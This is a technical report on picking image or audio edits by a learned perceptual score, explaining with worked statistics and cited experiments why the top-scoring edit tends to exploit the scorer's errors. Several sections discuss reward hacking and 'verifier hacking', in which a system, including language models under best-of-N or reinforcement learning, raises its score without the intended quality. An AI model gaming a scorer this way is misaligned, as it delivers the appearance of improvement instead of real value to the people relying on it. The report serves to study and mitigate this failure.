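# Choosing edits by a learned perceptual score: when the score rises and the intended property does not

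## Learned perceptual scorers and the search for a higher-scoring edit

A learned perceptual scorer is a model that predicts how people would judge an image or a recording, such as how safe a street looks, how attractive a photograph is, or how clear a voice sounds on a phone line. Engineers train these models on human ratings because asking people about every new item would cost too much. Some users want only the score, for instance to map how safe a city's streets look. Others use the scorer in a search, where software makes different edits to a photograph, the scorer rates each version, and the software returns the one with the highest score.

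The score is meant to predict people's judgments, and sometimes people do agree with it. But the software keeps any edit that raises the score, whether or not people would notice or welcome the change.

### From ratings to a scale

The simplest way to collect ratings is to ask for a number. In a standard speech-quality test, listeners hear a clip of four to eight seconds and grade it from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). The average of their grades is the clip's mean opinion score. Laboratories run these tests in quiet rooms, but the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* covers online tests, in which listeners grade speech at home on their own devices.

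One person's grade of 4 may be another person's 3, so many studies instead show two items side by side and ask a question such as "Which place looks safer?" Such questions are easy to answer, but the answers are only wins and losses, which researchers then have to convert into a scale.

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a number s and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

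P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose 100 people compare street A with street B and 73 pick A. Another 100 people compare B with street C, and 62 pick B. Inverting the formula gives s(A) − s(B) = ln(73/27), about 1.0, and s(B) − s(C) = ln(62/38), about 0.5. Only differences matter, so we can set C to 0, which puts B at 0.5 and A at 1.5. With a gap of 1.5, the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 should pick A over C, even though nobody compared those two streets. Real data contain thousands of items and many contradictory answers, so no set of scores fits exactly, and the software finds the set that makes the recorded answers most probable.

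These numbers exist only for streets that people compared. A scorer has to handle new images, so a neural network computes the number from the image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for training scorers of generated images. The network scores both images in a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into the probability of the person's choice, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen image 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss across pairs. With opinion scores the procedure is simpler, since the network can predict the grade directly and training reduces the error.

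### Three scorers

The best-known data on how streets look come from an online game, Place Pulse. In *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) showed volunteers random pairs of Google Street View images from 56 cities and asked one of six questions, such as which place looked safer, livelier or more depressing. The 81,630 volunteers made 1.17 million choices about 110,988 images, and 370,134 of those choices concerned safety. That is only about three comparisons per image and question, while a common ranking algorithm needs 24 to 36 to give an image a stable rating. Dubey and colleagues therefore trained a network directly on the pairs, without first computing a score for each image. In place of the Bradley–Terry loss, they used a ranking loss that penalizes the network only when it scores the losing street higher. A second part of the network was trained to predict the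 winner. The best version picked the same street as the volunteer on 73.5% of the pairs kept out of training. They left out ties, which made up 13.2% of the answers.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is much simpler. OpenAI's CLIP network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the predictor computes a weighted sum of them. LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for training image models, trained the predictor on answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The ratings covered about 250,000 photographs from the website dpchallenge.com and 15,000 logos, and there were another 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images. Some larger versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann's team kept the simple one because its rankings looked best to them. The predictor was later used to select the training images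 for the first Stable Diffusion image generator. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often use it to grade generated images too, although the ratings it was trained on came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to score an image together with the text prompt that produced it. Trained annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt. Each ranking gives many pairwise comparisons, up to 36 for nine images, and 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs in total. The network learned from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. On test prompts, it agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time.

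An accuracy of 65.1% is above the 50% expected by chance and close to the rate at which people agree with each other. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. Accuracy on this test has risen slowly since then. Su and colleagues report 66.8% for a newer scorer, HPSv3, which was trained on more than a million pairs. Results are similar for photo retouching. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) compared nine quality scores with the choices of 157 raters. The best score matched the raters' majority on 64.0% of pairs and the worst on 53.1%, while a single rater matched the majority of the others on 67.3%.

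A good scorer agrees with people nearly as often as people agree with one another, but it can still miss much of what a picture contains. When Su and colleagues gave ImageReward pictures, each with one correct and one incorrect description of where the objects were, it scored the correct description higher in 52.0% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### The score, the judgement and the purpose

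Write x for the source image or recording, e for an edit, and e(x) for the result. The edit space E is the set of all edits that the software may make. It can be tiny, such as the positions of eight sliders, or enormous, such as every possible change to every pixel. With f for the scorer, the task is to find

e* = argmax f(e(x)), over all e in E

that is, the permitted edit whose result scores highest.

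Human judgement, h, is a different function, defined as the average answer of a stated group of people to a stated question about the item. The definition includes both the group and the question because, for example, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *It's not you, it's me* that men and women rate the safety of the same streets differently.

Both stand in for the intended property, which the editing is meant to increase. A city that wants its streets to look safer may really want residents to walk home at night without being robbed. A phone company may seek a high mean opinion score because it wants callers to understand each other, but a recording can sound smooth with half its consonants missing. Human judgement is usually the best available evidence about the intended property, but it is a measurement and can be wrong.

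The score gain is f(e(x)) − f(x), the rise in the scorer's output after an edit. The real gain is h(e(x)) − h(x), the rise in human judgement after the same edit. Suppose a scorer rates a photograph of an underpass 4.1 out of 10, and 5.0 after software brightens the lamps. The score gain is 0.9. If 200 local residents compare the two versions and 104 say the brighter one looks safer, the real gain on the Bradley–Terry scale is ln(104/96), or 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero with 200 people. A survey about photographs cannot show whether brighter lamps in the actual underpass would prevent robberies.

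Real gains can be small. *NICER* (Fischer, Kobs and Hotho, 2020) presents an automatic photo enhancer that maximises an aesthetic score. When 51 people compared its edits with the originals, they preferred the edit in 53.7% of cases. Treated as a two-way choice, that is a real gain of about 0.15 in log-odds.

The two gains are not necessarily in the same unit. For a scorer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a score gain of 1 predicts that 73% of people will pick the edited version, which can be tested by showing people both versions. A gain of 1 from the LAION predictor predicts a one-point increase on a ten-point liking scale. The Place Pulse ranking loss specifies only which image should score higher, so the size of a gain from a network trained with it does not correspond to a fixed share of votes. For such a network, the fair comparison is whether people prefer the edited version at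 all, and whether they prefer it more when the score rises more.

### How software looks for the edit

A photo editor's sliders provide a ready-made edit space. *NIMA* (2017) presents a network that predicts aesthetic ratings and uses it to choose the settings of a tone enhancer and a noise remover. The network tends to give higher scores to high-contrast images with boosted detail. Fischer and colleagues connected a retrained version of this network to eight filters, including contrast, saturation and haze removal. Their program calculates how the score would change with each setting, moves all eight settings slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. A penalty on large settings keeps the result near the original.

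In best-of-N, the editor produces N candidates, for example from N random seeds, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no access to the internals of the scorer or the editor. Xu and colleagues chose among 64 generated images per prompt this way. N sets the search strength, meaning how strongly the search optimises for a high score. In other methods, the number of optimisation steps or the weight on the score sets it.

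Stepwise local search improves one candidate gradually through small changes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The method starts with one noise pattern, draws N others at a fixed distance from it, generates and scores an image from each, and repeats from the pattern whose image scored highest. An editing program can do the same with small variations on its current edit.

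When the scorer and generator are both neural networks, software can use the scorer's gradient to calculate which small change to the generator's internal numbers would raise the score fastest, then make that change. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) applies this to real photographs. It first works backwards from the photograph to the noise from which a diffusion model would reproduce it, then adjusts that noise towards an aesthetic score of 10, the top of the scale. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) computes the gradient in a less demanding way, and goes only part of the way back to noise to preserve more of the original content. Following the gradient takes considerable computation, and in image generation Ma and colleagues found no significant advantage over local search.

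Finally, a language model can propose edits in words. In *PhotoAgent* (Yao, You and colleagues, 2026), a model that reads both images and text suggests changes to the photograph, such as adding a sun to a dim sky. A planner tries sequences of these changes at low resolution, spending most of its effort on those that score well. The system then carries out the most promising few properly, and keeps the best result only if it scores higher than the photograph did before. *BluePixel* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a learned judge scores each candidate and returns comments that guide the next attempt.

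### What people want from it

Photo enhancement is the most common purpose of such a search, since most people who take photographs lack the time or training to retouch them. In urban design, a planner could compare a dozen cheap changes to a street before paying for any of them. Engineers developing software to clean up noisy speech can tune it to raise a predicted opinion score without recruiting listeners to rate every version. Researchers can also use edits to learn what affects a score, rather than to produce a better image. In *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, Tang and Law (2026) make named changes to street photographs, such as removing graffiti, to learn which of them shift predicted safety. They leave human judgments of the edits to a later study.

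All of these uses treat the score as a proxy for something else, which is known to be risky. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The machine-learning counterpart is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without achieving what its designers wanted. Ma and colleagues observed a version of this while selecting generated images by score and called it "verifier hacking". The corresponding term for edits is scorer exploitation, which means raising the score with an edit that brings no matching real gain.

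Quality scores can favour edits that people do not prefer, even when the software did not search for a high score. Goyal and colleagues compared their retouching software, ATune, with two rivals, each on the photo collection that had supplied the rival's training examples. Eight of the nine quality scores favoured ATune's edits on both collections, but human raters chose them in 46.3% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 41.5% to 51.2%), which is about even at best. ATune uses one of the nine scores to set how large an improvement it aims for, but it uses no scorer when searching over the sliders. A program that tries thousands of edits and keeps the highest-scoring one relies far more on the score, so some of the gain it reports may not be real.

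## Why picking the top-scoring edit also picks the scorer's errors

Software that keeps the highest-scoring of many edits tends to keep one that the scorer overrates, even when the scorer is right on average.

### The best of 100 candidates

Write each edit's score gain S as its real gain G plus an error Z, all on the Bradley–Terry scale:

S = G + Z

The error Z is positive if the score rises by more than human judgement does. In the simplest case, the real gain G and the error Z are both normally distributed around zero across the candidate edits. They are also independent, so knowing an edit's real gain does not help predict its error.

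A high score gain can come from a large real gain, a lucky error, or some of each. On average, the two contribute in proportion to their variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply this model to language models. In the terms used here, an edit with score gain s has an average real gain of

s × var(G) / (var(G) + var(Z))

The fraction is the real share of the score gain.

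Suppose the software draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If real gains have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have one of 0.5, their variances add up to 1.25, so score gains have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The winner's expected score gain is then about 2.80. Real gains account for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance, so the expected real gain is 80% of 2.80, or 2.24, and the other 0.56 is error.

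A real spread of 1 might suit a collection of different photographs, but edits of a single photograph usually differ much less. If the real spread is 0.2 and the error spread stays at 0.5, the winner's expected score gain is 1.35. Only 0.04/0.29, or 14%, of that gain is real, so the expected real gain is 0.19. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a score gain of 1.35 predicts that 79% of people will prefer the edited version, whereas a real gain of 0.19 means that about 55% will.

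More candidates widen the gap:

| Candidates | Score gain (real spread 1) | Real gain (real spread 1) | Score gain (real spread 0.2) | Real gain (real spread 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.75 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 2.07 | 0.29 |

When the candidates' real gains have a spread of 0.2, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 adds 0.72 to the score gain but only 0.10 to the real gain.

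The scorer's errors are the same size in both cases, but it would appear far more accurate in a test on different photographs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the correlation between a measure and its goal as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the goal. Here ε is 0.5 across photographs and 2.5 across edits of one photograph, so the correlation between score and judgement is 0.89 across photographs and 0.37 across edits. Published accuracy figures mostly come from comparisons of different pictures, such as the pairs of streets that Dubey and colleagues used, so high accuracy in those tests does not show that the scorer can rank edits of one street.

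Keeping the error spread at 0.5 may be too pessimistic. If a scorer gives every night scene half a point too much, the original and the edited version both get the extra half point, so it cancels out of the score gain. If the error spread also shrank to a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.1, the correlation would be 0.89 again. But an edit can also introduce new errors, for example by adding an object that the scorer overrates. Measuring these errors requires human judgements of edited versions of the same photograph.

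### The optimizer's curse

The scorer in this model is unbiased because its overestimates and underestimates cancel across all edits. They don't cancel for the top-scoring edit, because an overestimate helps an edit reach the top. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. For example, if people cannot tell any of 100 edits from the original, every real gain is zero, but with an error spread of 0.5 the top-scoring edit still has an expected score gain of 1.25.

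Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and so overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to explain why best-of-N selection goes wrong.

If you know the variance of the real gains and the variance of the scorer's errors, you can correct the estimate by multiplying the score gain by the real gains' share of the total variance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. If the error variance is the same for every edit, the correction doesn't change which edit scores highest and only shows whether that edit is worth making.

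When error spreads differ between edits, the top-scoring edit may not have the largest expected real gain. Suppose a small exposure change has a score gain of 1.0 and an error spread of 0.2, while an unusual recolouring has a score gain of 1.3 and an error spread of 0.8. If the spread of real gains is 0.2 for both, the real shares of their score gains are 50% and 6%, so the expected real gains are 0.50 and 0.08. The exposure change is the better choice despite its lower score. Penalties for uncertainty are based on this reasoning.

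In this model, each extra candidate raises the expected real gain, if only slightly, so a larger search may waste effort but does not lower the expected quality. If the average edit makes a photograph worse, the winner of a small search may be worse than the original, but a larger search still improves on a smaller one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, quality rose with the score and then fell. They point out that it would always rise if no other effect were present. Continuing a search after human judgement stops improving, while the score still rises, is called over-optimisation. Explaining it requires dropping at least one of the model's assumptions.

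### Rare, very large errors

Under a normal distribution, an error twenty times the usual size practically never happens, but real scorers may make such errors more often. In the first worked case, where the real spread is 1, suppose that one edit in 1,000 also triggers a fault that adds 10 points to its score. With 100 candidates, about one search in ten includes such an edit. With 1,000 candidates, 63% of searches do, and that edit almost always gets the top score. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates therefore raises the expected score gain from 3.5 to 7.9 but lowers the expected real gain from 2.0 to 1.2.

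The scorer may have heavy-tailed errors rather than a single fault, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size increases. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that quality and error are independent and that error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. They prove that as the score required for acceptance rises, the average quality of accepted outputs falls back to the average of all outputs. This happens because a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, which is unrelated to quality. If the errors have light enough tails, enormous ones are so rare that a very high score also requires high quality, so stricter selection keeps improving quality as long as better outputs exist.

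El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same contrast. With normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), expected quality rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection.

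They also offer a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Choosing the best of 100 edits is about as strict as selecting the top 1%, which would require a correlation of 0.99995 to be safe.

It is unclear how often learned scorers have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two text scorers using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The scores looked light-tailed overall, though one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. This evidence is indirect because they measured the scores, not the errors.

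A perceptual scorer that only gives values from 1 to 5 has bounded errors, but they may still be much larger than the real gains. If real gains have a spread of 0.2, an error of 2 points is ten times that spread, and a few such errors are enough to determine which edit the search picks.

If the scorer's errors have heavy tails, quality can fall as the search tries more edits. Heavy tails don't explain why the chosen edit would be worse than an average one, though, because independent errors, however large, can only reduce the real gain to that of an average edit.

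### Errors that grow as quality falls

Sharpening a photograph slightly makes it crisper, but sharpening it too much puts bright halos around every edge, and people like the result less. A scorer that has learned to link crisp edges with good photographs may keep giving higher scores as sharpening increases, in which case its error is largest for the most oversharpened photographs.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and quality are independent. If both still follow normal distributions, the real share becomes

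(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the real gain, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between the gain and the error, which is negative if errors tend to be larger where quality is lower. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the share positive.

Edits of one photograph can easily violate that assumption. In the second worked case, a is 0.04 and b is 0.25. If real gain and error have a correlation of −0.6, then c is −0.06 and the real share is −0.02/0.17, or −12%. The best-scoring of 100 edits then has an expected score gain of 1.03 but an expected real gain of −0.12. People like it less than the average edit, and a larger search lowers the expected real gain further.

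In the first case, no correlation could make the share negative, because a is 1 and c cannot go below −0.5. The share can turn negative only if the errors vary more than the real gains do. So the same scorer could be useful for choosing among different photographs but harmful for choosing among edits of one photograph.

If the errors are also heavy-tailed, the damage may have no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail where quality is lower. As selection gets stricter, expected quality falls towards minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the errors at each level of quality would not reveal the problem.

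The weight of the error's tail does not by itself determine how strict selection affects the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which strict selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

This kind of dependence may explain why Gao's group observed over-optimisation even though the text scorers that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Light-tailed errors should not cause over-optimisation if they are independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors often have features that people dislike. They also show that errors can do damage without favouring the worst outputs. In one of their examples, only middling outputs have errors, so the highest scores go to middling outputs and stricter selection stops improving quality.

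### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by cause. Its regressional variant is the selection effect from the first worked example, where picking the highest score on an imperfect measure also favors errors that raise the score. A program might make 100 nearly identical crops of a portrait and keep the one whose score is most inflated by error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

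The extremal variant occurs when the search reaches edits where the usual relationship between score and judgement no longer holds. Suppose people gave higher ratings to holiday photographs with richer colours. A scorer trained on those ratings may learn the rule that more saturation is always better, which is accurate enough within the training data but wrong outside it. The search would then end with orange faces and glowing grass, which hardly any training photograph contained.

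In other cases, the relationship changes past some point. Brightening a dark photograph reveals detail in the shadows, but once the sky reaches the maximum pixel value and turns blank white, further brightening destroys detail.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in language models. Strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. According to *Embedded Agency*, this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger. A small trial search may therefore not reveal the problem.

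A fixed target score can push a search towards the scorer's errors. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that the highest score a generated image can reach differs from prompt to prompt. They argue that training towards one target for all prompts drives some images into shortcuts. The diffusion method that adjusts every photograph towards an aesthetic score of 10 seems open to the same problem, because a photograph of a car park, for example, may have no version that people like and that also scores near 10.

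Ba and colleagues also trained an image generator to raise only its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.27%, while two scores meant to predict human preference had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%. No people judged the images, so the comparison shows only that the scores moved in opposite directions.

In the causal variant, the software changes something that goes along with good ratings but does not produce them. Suppose skilled photographers often put a thin black border around their pictures. Bordered pictures then get high ratings because the photographers who add borders also compose well. Software that adds a border to a dull snapshot raises the score without improving the composition. This can happen even if the scorer was accurate on the original photographs, because a border added by the software no longer indicates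 a skilled photographer.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. If a stock-photo website ranks uploads by an aesthetic score, photographers will find out which filter raises the score and apply it to everything, and the top of the ranking will then be filled by those who know about the filter. There is no second party when a program searches through its own edits. Engineers call tiny pixel changes that fool a network "adversarial examples", but when the program's own search produces them, they fit the extremal or causal variant better.

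The variants often occur together. When a search selects a sharpening edit, the scorer can overrate it by chance, the amount of sharpening can be outside the range in the training data, and sharpness can be a cue that was merely correlated with good photographs in the past.

### Measured curves for language models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation are early results on language models with a simulated judge. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure quality at many levels of search strength, which would have taken too many human ratings. In place of people, they used a large scorer with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers that a small scorer rated highly and scored them with the gold model.

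They measured search strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from what the language model would produce without selection. For best-of-N it follows from N alone:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this gives 0 for N = 1, 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Except when N is small, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3.

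Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the gold model's score followed two curves:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

In reinforcement learning, repeated training steps change the language model itself, making high-scoring answers more likely. The number α describes how much the search helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the method and the scorer. Gao and colleagues connect α with the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and think the extremal variant is mostly responsible for β.

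The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows so slowly with N, losing the gain takes a far larger N than reaching the peak. If the peak were at N = 100, the gain would not disappear until N reached about 5 million. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences, because each training step starts from where the previous one ended. It also diverged more than best-of-N for the same improvement and for the same decline. At equal scores from the small scorer, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

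Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger scorers and those trained on more data remained more reliable under search. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

That successful prediction shows the formula is more than a convenient fit, but only for this set-up. The gold model is itself a learned scorer from the same family as the small ones, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment also does not measure any difference between the gold model's score and what people want. There is no particular reason to expect the same α and β for photographs, and the curves may have other shapes there.

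### When selection has to fail

In 2025, theorists worked out more precisely when best-of-N selection stops helping. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give an upper limit on how far the selected output can fall short of an ideal one. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, the limit is

C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

Here ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and C is large if the generator rarely produces good ones. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output, but the second term grows with N. An intermediate N is therefore best, and it is larger for more accurate scorers.

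The √N arises because a small average error can include a few large ones. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 is compatible with perfect scores for 99 edits in 100 and an error of 1 for the remaining one. A search through 100 edits finds at least one such edit 63% of the time, and picks it. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall can grow this way, so the second term is not just an artifact of a conservative proof. This is a worst case, though, and a scorer whose errors are spread evenly would do better.

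They also show that best-of-N, with a well-chosen N, can be about as good as any method if the generator produces every kind of good output often enough. Under weaker conditions it can be clearly worse than the best method, and a more cautious selection rule does better and does not deteriorate as N grows. In one experiment on school math problems, increasing N first raised the share of correct answers and then lowered it. These answers can be checked directly, so the decline did not depend on a simulated judge.

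Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways quality can change as the search gets stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They state that quality can change direction at most once for any bounded measure of it. This claim is too strong, but it holds if quality plotted against the score also changes direction at most once. In the example with the faulty scorer, the expected real gain falls to about 0.8 at 3,000 candidates. It rises back to 1.3 by 10,000 because the search then finds several faulty edits and picks the best of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for one kind of skewed error also show quality rising, falling and rising again, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable.

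The same mathematics shows which edits people would need to judge. Rank all possible edits by score, and let q(u) be the average real gain of edits that score higher than a fraction u of the others. The expected real gain for the best of N is then

∫ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

so human judgements at different points in the ranking are enough to predict the whole curve. The difficulty is that nearly all the weight lies at the top. For N = 100, half of it falls on the highest-scoring 0.7% of edits, and for N = 1,000 on the highest-scoring 0.07%. A test with 200 randomly chosen edits would include one or two from the first group and probably none from the second.

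## How search strength and the range of edits change the result

According to the theory above, a stronger search can help, waste effort or do damage, depending on the scorer's errors. Researchers have tested this on images by varying the strength of the search and how much it may change. The narrowest searches choose among finished pictures, wider ones adjust the picture or the noise it is generated from, and the widest retrain the generator. The experiments in this section evaluated results with other scorers, language models that can read images, or the researchers' own judgment, rather than a panel of people, so a "loss" usually means a fall in some other score.

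### Choosing among a generator's own pictures

Ma and colleagues used a generator that draws a requested class of object, such as a husky or a volcano. For each picture they tried up to 256 random noise patterns and kept the result that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested class. The classifier, built on CLIP or a similar network called DINO, predicts a label rather than a person's opinion, but selecting by its score works the same way.

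They then assessed sets of 50,000 selected pictures. The Inception Score, which is high when a second classifier confidently classifies each picture, kept improving as the search grew. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the whole set with those of real photographs, got worse once the search passed a certain size. This is the "verifier hacking" mentioned earlier, where "verifier" is their word for a scorer.

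With more search, precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real photographs, went up. Recall, which measures how much of the real photographs' variety the generated set covers, went down. By these measures, the problem was that the pictures became too alike, though individually they did not get worse. For example, if a classifier is most certain about huskies seen head-on, the search will pick a head-on husky every time, even though each picture may be good.

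Getting the same edits in every image doesn't matter to someone retouching a single portrait. But a planning office that edits 500 street photographs to look safer learns little about the individual streets if every photograph gets the same sunshine and flower boxes.

Local search lost less variety than random search, but with a larger step size the loss returned, and FID began to rise after about 1,000 runs of the network. FID improved when Ma and colleagues instead selected pictures for their effect on the FID of the whole set, which suggests that scoring each picture separately caused the problem.

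They also tested pictures made from written prompts, generating 96 candidates for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench and keeping the one with the highest score. The scorers were the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as an outside judge to grade the winners from 0 to 100 on five qualities, and the last column gives the average.

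| Scorer used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one picture) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

Selecting pictures by their aesthetic score made them match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting for prompt match slightly lowered their aesthetic scores. Selecting with ImageReward, which was trained on judgements of both, raised every score. Ma and colleagues count the first two cases as verifier hacking too. They suspect that the aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to highly stylised pictures that stray from the prompt.

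Calling this scorer exploitation stretches the term. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so a high score for a beautiful picture of the wrong thing is not an error about attractiveness. It would be scorer exploitation if the pictures that average 6.38 looked no better to people than those that average 5.79, and only human judgments could settle that. The table does show that a property the predictor doesn't measure got worse.

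That penalty is only 2 to 3%, and Gemini's grade rose with every scorer used for selection. At 96 candidates, local search, which had helped with variety, gave lower grades and slightly lower scores than the freer random search for every scorer here. Ma and colleagues point out that their search leaves the generator unchanged. Every candidate is a picture the generator could have produced without the search, so the winner may be unusual but is unlikely to be broken.

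In one test, Ma and colleagues selected pictures by their average rank on all three scorers, and 64 rounds of search raised the overall grade Gemini gave them from 84.3 to 88.1. Originality rose by 7.8 points, emotional resonance by 5.4 and accuracy to the prompt by 4.5. Visual quality, already at 93, rose by 0.6, and internal consistency stayed the same. These results call for some caution, because a language model's grade for emotional resonance is weak evidence that people would like the picture more.

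### What more candidates add

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, ran the DrawBench test with a different kind of generator and up to 390 candidates per prompt. Other scorers were again the judges. When they selected by aesthetic score, they got these averages:

| Candidates | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
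|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 195 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The aesthetic scores closely follow the normal model from the previous section. If pictures for the same prompt have a spread of 0.38 points, that model predicts winning scores of 6.93, 7.10 and 7.18. In this range, the scores show no sign of a heavy tail, though their errors could still have one.

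Most of the aesthetic gain and most of the loss on the other two scores had already appeared at 54 candidates. Going to 390 candidates increased the gain and the loss by roughly the same proportion. If the loss accelerates beyond some point, this search did not reach it.

Beam search reaches a higher score with the same number of pictures. This generator builds a picture in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. At each stage, beam search completes a few unfinished pictures in several ways, scores the results, and continues from the unfinished pictures whose completions scored best. After scoring 390 pictures, it reached an aesthetic score of 7.75, with a CLIPScore of 0.67 and an ImageReward of 0.95.

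The aesthetic score rose by 1.69 on a ten-point liking scale, yet ImageReward, which was also trained on people's preferences, hardly changed. The pictures may have become more attractive but matched their prompts less well, so that the two effects cancelled out in ImageReward. Or much of the rise in the aesthetic score may have occurred without the pictures becoming more attractive. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

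Riise and colleagues also compared scorers on a task where the right answer is a matter of fact. They used 1,800 prompts that specified colours, shapes, textures, positions or numbers of objects. Each scorer picked the best of 195 pictures, and a separate set of models, including an object detector, checked whether the chosen picture matched the prompt. A higher number means a closer match.

| Scorer used for selection | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number |
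|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one picture) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
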